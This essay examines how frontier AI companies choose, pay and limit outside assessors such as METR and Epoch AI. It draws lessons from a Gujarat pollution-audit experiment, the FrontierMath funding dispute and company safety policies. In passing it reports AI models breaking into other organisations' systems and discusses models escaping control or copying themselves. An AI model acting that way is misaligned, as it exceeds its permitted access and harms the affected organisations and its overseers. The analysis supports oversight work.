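Under the old rules, auditors reported that 93% of plants met the limit for suspended particles in boiler smoke, but the colleges found that 59% exceeded it. Of the auditors' readings, 73% fell in a narrow band just below the limit, compared with 19% of the colleges' readings. A reading in that band lets the client pass without looking suspiciously low.

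The pattern was similar across all the pollutants.

| | Readings within the limit, according to the colleges | Readings within the limit, according to the auditors | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old rules | 56% | 85% | 29 points |
| New rules | 62% | 67% | 5 points |

*Calculated from the estimates of Duflo and colleagues and rounded.*

Auditors under the old rules falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit, and the reform cut this by 81%. It didn't end false reporting, since the auditors' particle readings still clustered below the limit more than they should have. Plants knew when the auditor was coming, and some may have run their filters harder that day. This could explain part of the gap without any dishonesty by the auditor, but plants under the new rules had the same opportunity.

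Fifteen audit firms worked under both sets of rules in 2010, and they reported more violations at plants under the new rules. Because the same firms did both kinds of audit, the difference came from the terms of the work, not from better terms attracting more honest auditors.

The plants also reduced their pollution. About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new rules than at plants under the old ones (a standard deviation measures how widely the readings vary). Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. A few extremely dirty plants under the old rules account for part of the result. Capping the highest 1% of readings roughly halves the reduction, though Duflo and colleagues give reasons to think those readings were genuine.

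The share of readings within the limit barely rose, because the plants that cleaned up were mostly the worst polluters, which were the most likely to be punished. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70% of cases when pollution exceeded ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% when it was less than one and a half times the limit.

### Why nobody knows which part worked

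Every plant in the reformed group got all the changes at once, so comparing the two groups can't separate the effect of assigned auditors from that of central payment, re-checks or pay for accuracy. The researchers had too few plants to test each change alone, and they doubted that some would work alone. A plant that could still choose its auditor would look for a lenient one even if a central pool paid, and a well-paid auditor whom nobody checked could keep the extra money and still invent readings.

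Two findings suggest that checking and rewarding accuracy mattered, though neither comes from a randomised comparison. Reported pollution at the reformed plants fell through the first year, then jumped at the start of the second, when pay for accuracy began. Auditors working under the old rules also reported more accurately if one of their clients had recently been re-checked. The experiment does not prove that a central pool makes auditors honest.

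The old system shows that some popular remedies aren't enough. Auditors needed government certification, could stay with a client only for a limited time, and risked expulsion, but they still misreported on a large scale.

### A smokestack and a frontier model

In Gujarat, a second team could measure pollution in the same chimney and compare its reading with the auditor's, and the law set a limit on emissions. A frontier model's risk has neither a measurable true value nor a legal limit.

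This matters least for the parts of an assessment that resemble a measurement. If a developer's chosen assessor reports that filters stop 80% of attacks, a second assessor can repeat the test, if the company has kept the same versions of the model and the filters. A judgement that the overall risk is "low" is much harder to check. Two honest assessors can disagree because they start from different assumptions, and assumptions mattered a great deal when METR estimated Anthropic's speedup. Paying assessors for accuracy would therefore transfer badly from pollution audits to such judgements. If a bonus depended on agreeing with a second assessor, each would have a reason to guess what the other would say.

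Dishonesty would also be harder to detect. In Gujarat, the crowding of pollution readings below the limit was visible because there were hundreds of them. Anthropic's August estimate of its own speedup was a single number, so no statistical test could show whether it was honest.

Random assignment would also need to change. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year, and an audit took about three days on site. Few organisations can assess a frontier developer, and they need far longer to understand what they are assessing. Duflo and colleagues anticipate this problem for complex businesses and suggest assigning auditors for more than a year.

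The plants cut their pollution because a regulator punished the worst polluters. An honest report about an AI company might change much less if no authority has decided which results are unacceptable.

The basic conflict of interest also applies to AI. Duflo and colleagues believe it exists in all third-party audit markets. They accept that concern for reputation may restrain auditors more where there are few of them, as in AI, but they don't think American financial history justifies relying on it. Their evidence applies most directly to the paid audits that Illinois will require. It is weaker evidence about METR, which takes no fee and has published findings that its hosts disliked, though the developer still decides whether to give it access.

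### Fees for other work

Paying for audits from a pool would not remove the conflict of interest that arises when an auditor also sells consulting to the company it audits. Arthur Andersen earned slightly more from consulting for Enron than from auditing it. Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, write that the firm ignored signs of fraud rather than upset a valuable client. Even if somebody else had paid Andersen's audit fee, the consulting contracts would still have given it a reason to ignore those signs.

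American lawmakers responded by restricting the other services an auditor could sell to its clients. Three former chairmen of the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates the stock market, testified in favour of making companies change auditors regularly, but that proposal failed. Companies still choose their auditors. In AI, the concern about auditors selling other services applies to Accenture's other business with Anthropic.

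### How AI assessors are funded now

METR depends on donations. An early large grant came from a philanthropic initiative that raised about $38 million for METR's joint project with the research organisation RAND, including around $17 million for METR's work, according to METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024). In August 2026, METR announced roughly $71 million in commitments. CNBC compares this with total contributions of $13.6 million in 2024, though donors may pay the commitments over several years.

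METR also lists the UK's AI Security Institute among its funders and has a small contract to advise the European AI Office. According to METR's *Why donate?*, its ban on money from AI companies also covers donations made or directed by employees of frontier companies. Barnes had earlier written in *ElizabethBarnes's quick takes* that METR was open to donations from individual employees, excluding senior decision-makers, as long as these made up less than half of its funding. The stricter rule was wise because employees often own shares in the company being assessed.

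Donors who give to METR because they fear a catastrophe may find an alarming report more interesting than a dull one. That would push METR toward overstating risk, the opposite of the pressure from a developer's money. A wide range of donors reduces this problem, because METR could then disappoint any one of them without losing much of its funding.

METR does accept free use of the companies' models, which it describes as "significant". The cash value may be modest next to its donations, since the $400,000 worth of access it used for the Hugging Face investigation is less than 1% of $71 million. But some of what the companies provide, such as early access to an unreleased model, isn't for sale, so METR couldn't replace it with donors' money if a company took offence and withdrew it.

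Commercial assessors have investors or clients to satisfy. Vals AI, a for-profit company that tests how models perform on industry-specific tasks, raised $40 million in August 2026 and has grown from eight employees to about 30 this year, CNBC reports. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that an auditor with an unflattering report has to ask, "Is my business going to dry up?"

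Donations and commissioned work both fund Epoch AI, the research group behind the capabilities index that METR used at Anthropic. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists work for OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI, among others. The group says there that it aims to charge at least as much as industry consultants and that it uses any profit to subsidise its public research. One philanthropic funder, Coefficient Giving, gave about $48 million of the roughly $50 million in donations whose amounts Epoch AI discloses.

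Epoch AI also invests part of its funds in semiconductor and AI stocks, so that it will have more money in the scenarios where its work matters most. That reason is coherent, but these are awkward investments for a group that publishes scores for AI companies' models.

### The FrontierMath dispute

One of Epoch AI's commissions shows how a funder can gain an advantage without influencing any result. In November 2024, Epoch AI announced FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems to which more than 60 mathematicians had contributed. It kept the problems unpublished so that companies couldn't train their models on the answers. On 20 December, OpenAI announced a new model, o3, and claimed a score of about 25% on the benchmark. That day, Epoch AI thanked OpenAI for its support for the first time, in a new version of its paper.

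A post on the forum LessWrong, *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, drew attention to this in January 2025 and complained that many contributors hadn't known. According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems, owned them, and had access to the questions and solutions, except for the solutions to a set of 50, which Epoch AI would keep to itself. Under the contract, Epoch AI needed OpenAI's permission to disclose OpenAI's involvement publicly. Epoch AI had asked for it before the November announcement but got it only shortly before the launch of o3.

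The contract allowed Epoch AI to tell the mathematicians that an AI company was sponsoring the work, but Epoch told only some of them. Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI called this a mistake and said the group should have negotiated harder for the right to be open. He added that OpenAI had agreed not to train on the problems, but only verbally.

Several commenters on the post thought a promise about training didn't address the problem. A company that can run a benchmark whenever it likes can compare many versions of a model and develop the ones that score best, without training on the answers. Its competitors couldn't do this with FrontierMath.

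None of this shows that o3's score was false. The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* reports that Elliot Glazer, Epoch AI's lead mathematician, believed OpenAI had reported the score accurately, but said Epoch AI couldn't vouch for it until it had tested the model on the 50 reserved problems. That set was still unfinished at the time.

Those 50 problems serve much the same purpose as the colleges' visits in Gujarat, but they could expose only a grossly inflated score. If a model can really solve 25% of such problems, its score on 50 of them will fall anywhere from about 13% to 37% in 19 cases out of 20, through chance alone.

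Epoch AI now discloses OpenAI's funding and exclusive access to part of the benchmark. Readers can therefore discount the results, which they couldn't do in November 2024.

### Pooled and public money

Koivula and Tlaie propose that AI companies pay into a common fund run by an independent nonprofit, which would choose and pay the assessors. They suggest that each company contribute 0.05% of its investment in general-purpose AI, or about $10 million to $50 million for each of the top companies. The nonprofit would also set minimum qualifications for assessors and move them to a different company after a set period. Assessors would have a protected way to report interference.

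This plan includes assignment and central payment, the two parts of the Gujarat reform that took power away from the client. It is less specific about checking. It mentions the four-eyes principle, under which a second person reviews the work, but an unannounced re-check by a separate organisation would be a stronger test. In Gujarat the checkers came from colleges that would never compete for the same audits. AI assessment is such a small field that a checker would often be the assessor's rival or former colleague.

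The money looks sufficient, but finding people to carry out the audits would be harder. At the lowest price in the January 2026 audit proposal, even a $10 million contribution would pay for ten audits at the second level of assurance.

The plan's main weakness is that it relies on companies to join. Koivula and Tlaie want the Frontier Model Forum, the industry's own body, to bring the first members together and provide the initial money, which would give the companies some influence over who qualified as an assessor. A company that disliked its assessor could also stop contributing or refuse access. Even in Gujarat, where audits were compulsory, around 30% of the plants in the study submitted none in a typical year, and Duflo and colleagues found signs that, under the old rules, these included especially dirty plants. A voluntary fund would probably lose the companies that most needed an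 assessment.

A levy required by law would solve that problem if the law also gave the fund's assessors a right of access. CNBC reports that Anthropic has said funding should come from "pooled or government sources" in the long term. This is encouraging, but Anthropic currently chooses its own assessors, and its statement doesn't oblige it to do anything yet.

Another proposal would have the government license private assessors without paying them. Fathom, a policy nonprofit, published such a plan in June 2025 and helped draft part of the FRONTIER Act, the federal bill that would adopt it. Andrew Freedman, who runs Fathom, told CNBC that without government oversight, assessors who depend on AI companies for revenue could "start rubber-stamping stuff". He is right about the danger, but government certification didn't stop Gujarat's auditors from rubber-stamping. The regulator rarely gave their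 reports more than a glance. Licences would be a better safeguard if the government regularly repeated some of the assessors' work and withdrew licences from those who had misreported.

Governments could also pay for the assessments, as the UK does through its AI Security Institute, but the assessor then depends on politicians. A fund with its own legal mandate, financed by a compulsory levy, would be harder for a company or a minister to punish for an unwelcome report.

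## Why company policies leave independent assessment out

In every assessment in 2025 and 2026, the developer chose the assessor or had to agree to the work. The laws passed so far mostly keep that arrangement. The last column of the table roughly places each case on the four levels proposed in *Frontier AI Auditing* (January 2026), which range from short audits of one system to continuous checks meant to withstand deception. A question mark means the placement is uncertain.

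| Assessment or duty | Who chooses the assessor | Who pays | Who sets the scope | What the assessor sees | Who controls publication | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR's misalignment review at Anthropic, October 2026 | Anthropic | METR | One section of Anthropic's report | Anthropic's internal report | Anthropic, which had a veto | Below 1 |
| METR's study of AI R&D at Anthropic, August to October 2026 | Anthropic | METR | METR, with agreed interview topics | Internal data and about 15 interviews | METR, but Anthropic could remove non-public facts | 1 to 2? |
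| METR's team inside Anthropic, from October 2026 | Anthropic | METR | Anthropic's risks in general | Roughly what risk staff see | METR, with narrow redactions | 2? |
| Joint pilot at four companies, early 2026 | METR and the companies | METR | METR | Internal models, raw reasoning, private facts | METR, but companies could withhold facts or leave | 1 to 2? |
| METR's tests of OpenAI models before release | OpenAI | METR | Tests of one model | The model, its reasoning, OpenAI's answers | OpenAI | 1? |
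| Hugging Face investigation, summer 2026 | OpenAI | METR | Seven agreed questions | About 1,300 transcripts, nine researchers | METR, but OpenAI could remove non-public facts | No clear match |
| OpenAI's four agreements, November 2026 | OpenAI | METR for its own part, otherwise unclear | Agreed case by case | Selected models, records and staff | Mostly the assessors, after redaction | 1 to 2? |
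| Model tests by the UK's AISI | AISI, if the developer agrees | Taxpayers | AISI | Models, some without safeguards | AISI publishes, on unclear terms | 1? |
| EU Code of Practice | The company | The company | Tests for systemic risk | "Adequate" access | The company, in summary | 1? |
| Illinois audit, from 2028 | The company | The company | The law | Materials "reasonably necessary" | The company, which must publish a redacted report | 1? |
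| California's laws | The company, if it wants an assessor | The company | The company | Whatever the company allows | The company | None required |

*METR pays for its own work from donations.*

None of these cases clearly exceeds the second level, at which an auditor can catch selective reporting but still assumes that nobody is actively lying. Publication terms have improved most. In 2025 METR needed OpenAI's written approval to publish, and by late 2026 it could publicly dispute Anthropic's redactions. But companies made most of these improvements in contracts and announcements, and those other than Anthropic still promise very little in their policies.

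### Experts mostly favour it

Experts broadly support third-party assessment. *Towards best practices in AGI safety* (2023) reports a survey that asked 92 experts from AI companies, universities and civil society what the leading companies should do. Of the 51 who replied, 98% (all but one) somewhat or strongly agreed that companies should commission third-party audits of their models. But respondents on average agreed with all 50 statements in the survey, and agreeing didn't commit them to anything, so the result is weaker evidence of support than it may seem.

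A later survey of 76 experts is more informative because it covered 27 measures and asked which combination people preferred. The three most popular measures were third-party audits before release, risk assessments before release, and the sharing of information about incidents and security. More than 60% of the experts backed third-party audits in each of four risk areas, and more than 40% included them in their preferred combination. Company policies therefore omit one of the measures these experts favoured most, and there are at least six possible reasons.

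### The company pays for bad news

A developer that invites an assessor bears the cost of an unwelcome finding, in delays, lost customers or trouble with regulators, while the benefit goes largely to other people. Suppose, with invented figures, that a clean report is worth $20 million to a company in customers' trust and a damaging one costs it $300 million. If *p* is the chance of a damaging report, the company gains from inviting an assessor only when:

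(1 − *p*) × 20 > *p* × 300, so *p* < 20 ÷ 320 ≈ 6%

A company that is 99% sure of a clean report would invite an outside assessor, but one with a 10% doubt would not, even though the public has more reason to want the second company examined. A company risks much less by commissioning a report if it can veto publication. This may be partly why companies accepted outside assessors early on but kept control over publication.

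A company can also rewrite a promise that becomes inconvenient, as xAI did when it removed outside tests of safeguards from its draft policy. After Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026, a critic commenting under *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* objected that a company hasn't committed to pausing if it can change the commitment whenever it likes.

Holden Karnofsky, who led that rewrite, felt a strong pull under the old policy towards finding that Anthropic's models lacked the relevant capabilities. Staff knew that declaring a model over one of the higher thresholds could badly damage the company. He doesn't think they made unreasonable calls. Still, an outside assessor would be useful because it would feel that pull less strongly, if at all.

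One good reply is that breaking a promise has consequences. Anthropic, thezvi argues, made later trust and coordination harder by abandoning commitments people had relied on. Another good reply is that industries have sometimes organised their own inspections. After a steam boiler exploded at a German brewery in 1865, killing one person, more than 20 entrepreneurs founded an association to inspect and insure boilers, according to Koivula and Tlaie. The association became the first TÜV, one of the bodies that now inspect cars and certify medical devices.

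The brewers' example is encouraging, but a boiler explodes on its owner's premises, whereas much of the harm from an AI-assisted attack would fall on people who had no dealings with the developer. The developer would face lawsuits and lose reputation, but its losses would probably be much smaller than the total damage. Incentives therefore remain a strong explanation for why company policies leave independent assessment out, though they can change. Anthropic and OpenAI offered their deepest access in autumn 2026, after their own models had broken into other organisations' systems that summer.

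### Rivals may not wait

A company that delays a launch for an assessment may lose customers to a competitor that doesn't, and the public gains little safety if the competitor's model is just as dangerous. Several policies apply similar reasoning to safeguards. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), a brief from the research centre GovAI, counts thirteen published policies as of October 2025. At least six, those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon, refer explicitly or by implication to risk relative to competitors' models.

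OpenAI's 2025 clause allows the company to lower its safeguards if another developer releases a model with High or Critical capability and no comparable protection. OpenAI would first have to confirm this rigorously and judge that the change wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk. It also promises to announce the change and remain more protective than the other developer. Anthropic's May 2025 policy, which it has since replaced, allowed a similar step on the ground that the extra risk from Anthropic would be small.

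Williams and colleagues doubt that companies can make these judgements reliably. Anthropic applied stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4 while unsure whether the model needed them, and judging a competitor's model must be even harder. A competitor may keep some of its safeguards secret, which would lead outsiders to underestimate them. A company also can't assume that attackers already use the least protected model. Attackers may not know which model that is, or they may get more from two models together than from either alone.

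The reasoning is weakest for loss of control. If one poorly protected model has a 1% chance of escaping its developer's control, the chance that at least one of two such models does so is:

1 − 0.99² ≈ 2%

This assumes the two risks are independent. Each company added only as much risk as its rival, but the public is exposed to both risks.

An independent assessor with access to both companies could check whether a rival's safeguards were weaker. METR had inside access to four companies at once in early 2026, though it avoided drawing attention to comparisons between them. Without an assessor who has that access, a company that uses such a clause has to rely largely on its own guesses about a competitor. Competition therefore increases the need for independent assessment, but it also makes companies reluctant to be the first to adopt it.

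If competition were the main obstacle, companies would be more willing to accept duties that also applied to their rivals. OpenAI's and Anthropic's support for the Illinois audit law fits this prediction. Meta's refusal to sign the European Code fits less well, since most of its main competitors signed.

However, not every assessment delays a launch. METR's joint pilot ran on its own timetable, and a team working inside a company can study a model while it is still in development. Rivalry can also improve standards. When Anthropic's chief executive promised to embed outside evaluators, OpenAI's chief executive made a matching promise the same day. Williams and colleagues add that a reputation for safety can attract customers, partners and staff. Competition is a much better explanation for avoiding a fixed waiting period before release than for refusing to admit any outside assessors.

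### Secrets and leaks

Companies have good reasons to worry about the information assessors take away. Assessors also need to keep their exact test questions secret, because a developer that learns them can train its model to answer them. Ziosi and colleagues call this the problem of mutual privacy and find that researchers have barely explored it. Some researchers propose matching an assessor's access to the level of risk, from sending requests to the finished model up to examining its weights inside a secure computing environment.

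The cases show that companies can manage much of this danger when they want to, for example by having assessors work on company machines. An assessor could still remember a secret and repeat it at a later job, but companies run the same risk with every engineer who resigns.

Secrecy also can't justify all the restrictions companies have imposed. METR and Redwood had no right to disclose OpenAI's redactions to the summary of their summer pilot. If they had stated that OpenAI had removed material relevant to a conclusion, without describing the material, a competitor would have learned almost nothing.

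Confidentiality is hardest to handle when evidence is both commercially valuable and essential to the conclusion, such as the data behind METR's estimate of Anthropic's speedup. It is a good reason to keep such evidence from the public but a much weaker reason to keep it from a vetted assessor, and it does not justify leaving a general promise of assessment out of a policy.

### A "fabricated option"

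In October 2024, Anthropic published a revised policy under which its chief executive and its responsible scaling officer made most of the important decisions. *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a critical post, said that a more ambitious policy would involve strong third-party auditing. An Anthropic employee replied that he knew of no third party able to perform such an audit. He wrote that Anthropic had promised to seek expert feedback and fund new evaluators, but that a third-party audit seemed to him "a fabricated option" for the time being.

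The post's author answered that Anthropic could give METR better access before a release and let it publish its findings. A member of METR added that the organization was somewhat short of capacity and couldn't promise thorough evaluations for every leading company at short notice. But the member said the companies' willingness to share access and information was "a bigger bottleneck".

The METR member thought this was especially true of work that took little labour, such as commenting on a draft policy, going through a checklist of good testing practice, or placing one METR employee inside a company to observe its processes. If METR lacked the staff to run an agreed evaluation, it would expect to say so publicly, so that nobody blamed the company.

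Events in 2026 mostly support METR's side of this exchange. When Anthropic offered employee-like access two years after the discussion, METR found six people to use it. In the Hugging Face investigation, the small set of transcripts that OpenAI first selected limited the team before any staff shortage did.

The Anthropic employee also had a point, and it becomes stronger as companies give outsiders more access. Once OpenAI had provided more transcripts, the three investigators couldn't read them all themselves. METR's small staff is now working inside two of the largest developers. From 2028 Illinois will need competent auditors every year, even if the assessors that companies prefer are unavailable.

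Despite the shortage, a company could promise independent assessment with an exception like the one in the European Code. A firm promise could reduce the shortage, because people are more likely to found or join an assessment organisation if they expect it to have work. Karnofsky made this argument for committing Anthropic in advance to external review at a very high capability threshold, though he said the ideal threshold would have been somewhat lower.

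### Nothing agreed to audit against

An assessor needs some idea of what counts as good enough. The Frontier Model Forum writes that there are no technical standards for capability tests, so assessors design and analyse their studies differently, which makes their results hard to compare. Ziosi and colleagues find little agreement on the methods and scope of external assessments, or on how to disclose the results and act on them.

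A dispute in the discussion of Anthropic's 2024 policy shows this in practice. The company's original policy set a threshold of more than 50% success on certain tasks, as a sign that a model might be able to copy itself and operate on its own. In a later test report, Anthropic treated results on five tasks as an early warning below that threshold. *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* accused the company of misdescribing its own rule. An Anthropic employee disagreed, and another commenter reread both documents and concluded that the threshold applied to a whole class of tasks and that the five were only a sample. The author withdrew the accusation and apologised.

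The commenter also thought that the five tasks made a poor early warning. Suppose a model passes exactly half of all tasks of this kind, so that it is right at the threshold. The chance that it passes no more than two of five randomly chosen tasks is:

(1 + 5 + 10) ÷ 32 = 50%

So a test on five tasks could easily make such a model look safely below the threshold. Three well-informed readers had already disagreed about what the rule meant, so an auditor hired to check compliance would have had to interpret it before determining whether Anthropic had followed it.

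But assessors can do useful work without a standard. METR didn't need one to notice that Anthropic had counted a missing survey response as negative, or that a yes-or-no question hid large differences of opinion. Standards usually develop from repeated practice, and assessors can't learn which criteria work if companies wait for those criteria before giving assessors access.

Anyone deciding how to act on an assessment result needs a standard. The experts surveyed for *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025) generally agreed that neither companies nor governments should set thresholds alone. They also wanted different thresholds for different decisions, such as when to investigate further, add safeguards, pause development or allow a release. At present, a company's policy usually sets all of these thresholds, and the company can change them.

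### What a court might read

Lawyers may also advise a company against creating written evidence of danger. Williams and colleagues discuss a related problem, in which a company recognises a risk and adds safeguards, then weakens them because a competitor has none. If someone is later harmed, the company can hardly argue that nobody could have foreseen it. Williams and colleagues suggest that a company might be liable even if its own precautions wouldn't have prevented the harm, as some courts have held when a worker breathed asbestos at several employers' mines.

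The same logic could apply to an assessor's report. If METR warned a company in writing that its filters were weak and the company released the model anyway, a claimant's lawyer would want to use that warning as evidence. A company that expected this might prefer to hear the assessor's findings in conversation, or to have no assessor at all.

Fear of liability has the least evidence of these explanations. Companies explain their restrictions by citing commercial secrets and the danger of helping attackers or speeding up competitors. They seldom mention their own liability, though a company worried about it would have little reason to say so. The same fear would apply to internal tests, which companies already run and often publish. A good assessment can also help a company in court, as it may under California's SB 813.

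Assessors also face legal risks. According to Ziosi and colleagues, some researchers have proposed "safe harbour" agreements that would protect good-faith evaluators from lawsuits and account suspension. A legislature could go further and limit how claimants may use an assessor's findings, but it would have to avoid protecting companies that ignored clear warnings.

### The case for starting with vague promises

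Some of the people who designed these policies did not expect the first versions to be rigorous. Karnofsky, who helped METR develop the idea for the policies in 2023, compares those first versions in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency* (2024) to a software company's first release, which users try, criticise and help to improve. He discloses that he is married to Anthropic's president and, through her, has a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI.

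He argues that little is known about AI risks because developers face a wide range of possible harms from systems that don't exist yet, while nuclear engineers assess a limited set of accidents in a familiar kind of machine. He thinks risk management could take decades to mature at the usual pace, and that companies will probably promise nothing if critics insist on rigour from the beginning. He would rather judge companies by how often they revise their policies and whether they resolve the open questions they have listed.

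Policy revisions have had mixed results for outside assessment. Anthropic added external review of its risk reports and gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust a role in choosing reviewers. But OpenAI's second framework dropped the beta version's line about coordinating third-party auditing, and xAI deleted its promise of outside tests. Treating a policy as an early draft allows a company to improve it or quietly remove the difficult parts, without making improvement more likely.

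In *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction*, Karnofsky (2024) wrote that voluntary promises alone were unlikely to keep risks low, and that success would probably depend on qualified external auditors and on regulation. He sketched a timetable in which companies would experiment first, standards and third-party audits would receive more attention after one to two years, and regulation based on proven practices would become possible after about two years. He later suggested laws that would require audits but leave the details to companies.

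Parts of that forecast were quite accurate. Illinois passed such a law after 22 months, and outside assessors got much deeper access in the autumn of 2026. But the standards that were supposed to come before regulation still don't exist, so Illinois will require audits before anyone has agreed how to do them. Early, revisable promises seem to have helped lawmakers by giving them something to copy. The law also inherited the weaknesses of those promises, since an Illinois auditor will check a company against a framework the company wrote.

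### False comfort

Another defence of leaving audits out is that a bad audit may be worse than none. METR worried about this early on. In *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*, it said that nobody should think it had audited GPT-4 or Claude. Its early work with the companies consisted of informal pilots and research collaborations under nondisclosure agreements, and it had no right or responsibility to disclose what it found. The METR member in the 2024 discussion said METR wrote the statement because some people believed it formally oversaw all the leading companies and would warn the public of anything alarming.

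An invented example shows how large the misunderstanding could be. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a company has a serious hidden problem. A weak audit would find the problem 30% of the time and a strong one 90% of the time, and neither raises false alarms. After a clean report, the chance that the problem is there anyway is:

Weak audit: 0.10 × 0.70 ÷ (0.10 × 0.70 + 0.90) ≈ 7%

Strong audit: 0.10 × 0.10 ÷ (0.10 × 0.10 + 0.90) ≈ 1%

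The weak audit is useful because it lowers the risk from 10% to 7% and sometimes finds the problem. But it does harm if a customer or minister hears that the company "passed an audit", assumes the risk is about 1%, and drops another precaution.

An independent assessment can falsely comfort the public, so assessors should state clearly what they saw and who controlled the report, as METR now usually does. This danger isn't a good reason for a company to avoid assessment, because the public would then have only the company's own assurances, which can also be falsely comforting.

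### Three different gaps

The complaint that companies lack independent assessment can refer to three different faults, and the six explanations don't apply equally to all of them.

Some policies, such as OpenAI's of May 2026, contain no firm promise of independent assessment. Incentives explain this best, though competition also contributes. A company could promise an outside assessment of each major new model without revealing secrets or waiting for an agreed standard, and it could make an exception for when no qualified assessor is available. Legal caution may also contribute, because since January 2026 a company that breaks a firm promise can face penalties in California.

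Other promises, such as Amazon's statement about red-teaming and Altman's pledge of "employee-like access", don't specify terms. Practical explanations are more convincing here, because companies and assessors are still working out how to protect secrets, how many people an assessment needs and what it should cover. Nobody could have written all the details in 2023. Incentives still matter, since a company benefits from a promise that sounds generous but can later be interpreted narrowly. But by November 2026 companies had several sets of working terms to copy, so their vague promises were harder to excuse.

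The remaining fault is that even detailed terms have few consequences. A bad report triggers no automatic response, either at Anthropic or under the Illinois law, and more assessors or better protection for secrets wouldn't change this. Bad reports have so few consequences partly because there is no standard for how much risk is too much, and partly because of competition. A company that committed to stopping after a bad finding could lose its position to a rival that hadn't, which is part of why Anthropic gave up its unilateral commitments to pause. In Gujarat, a regulator imposed the consequences, and the European Commission now has comparable power over AI models sold in the EU.
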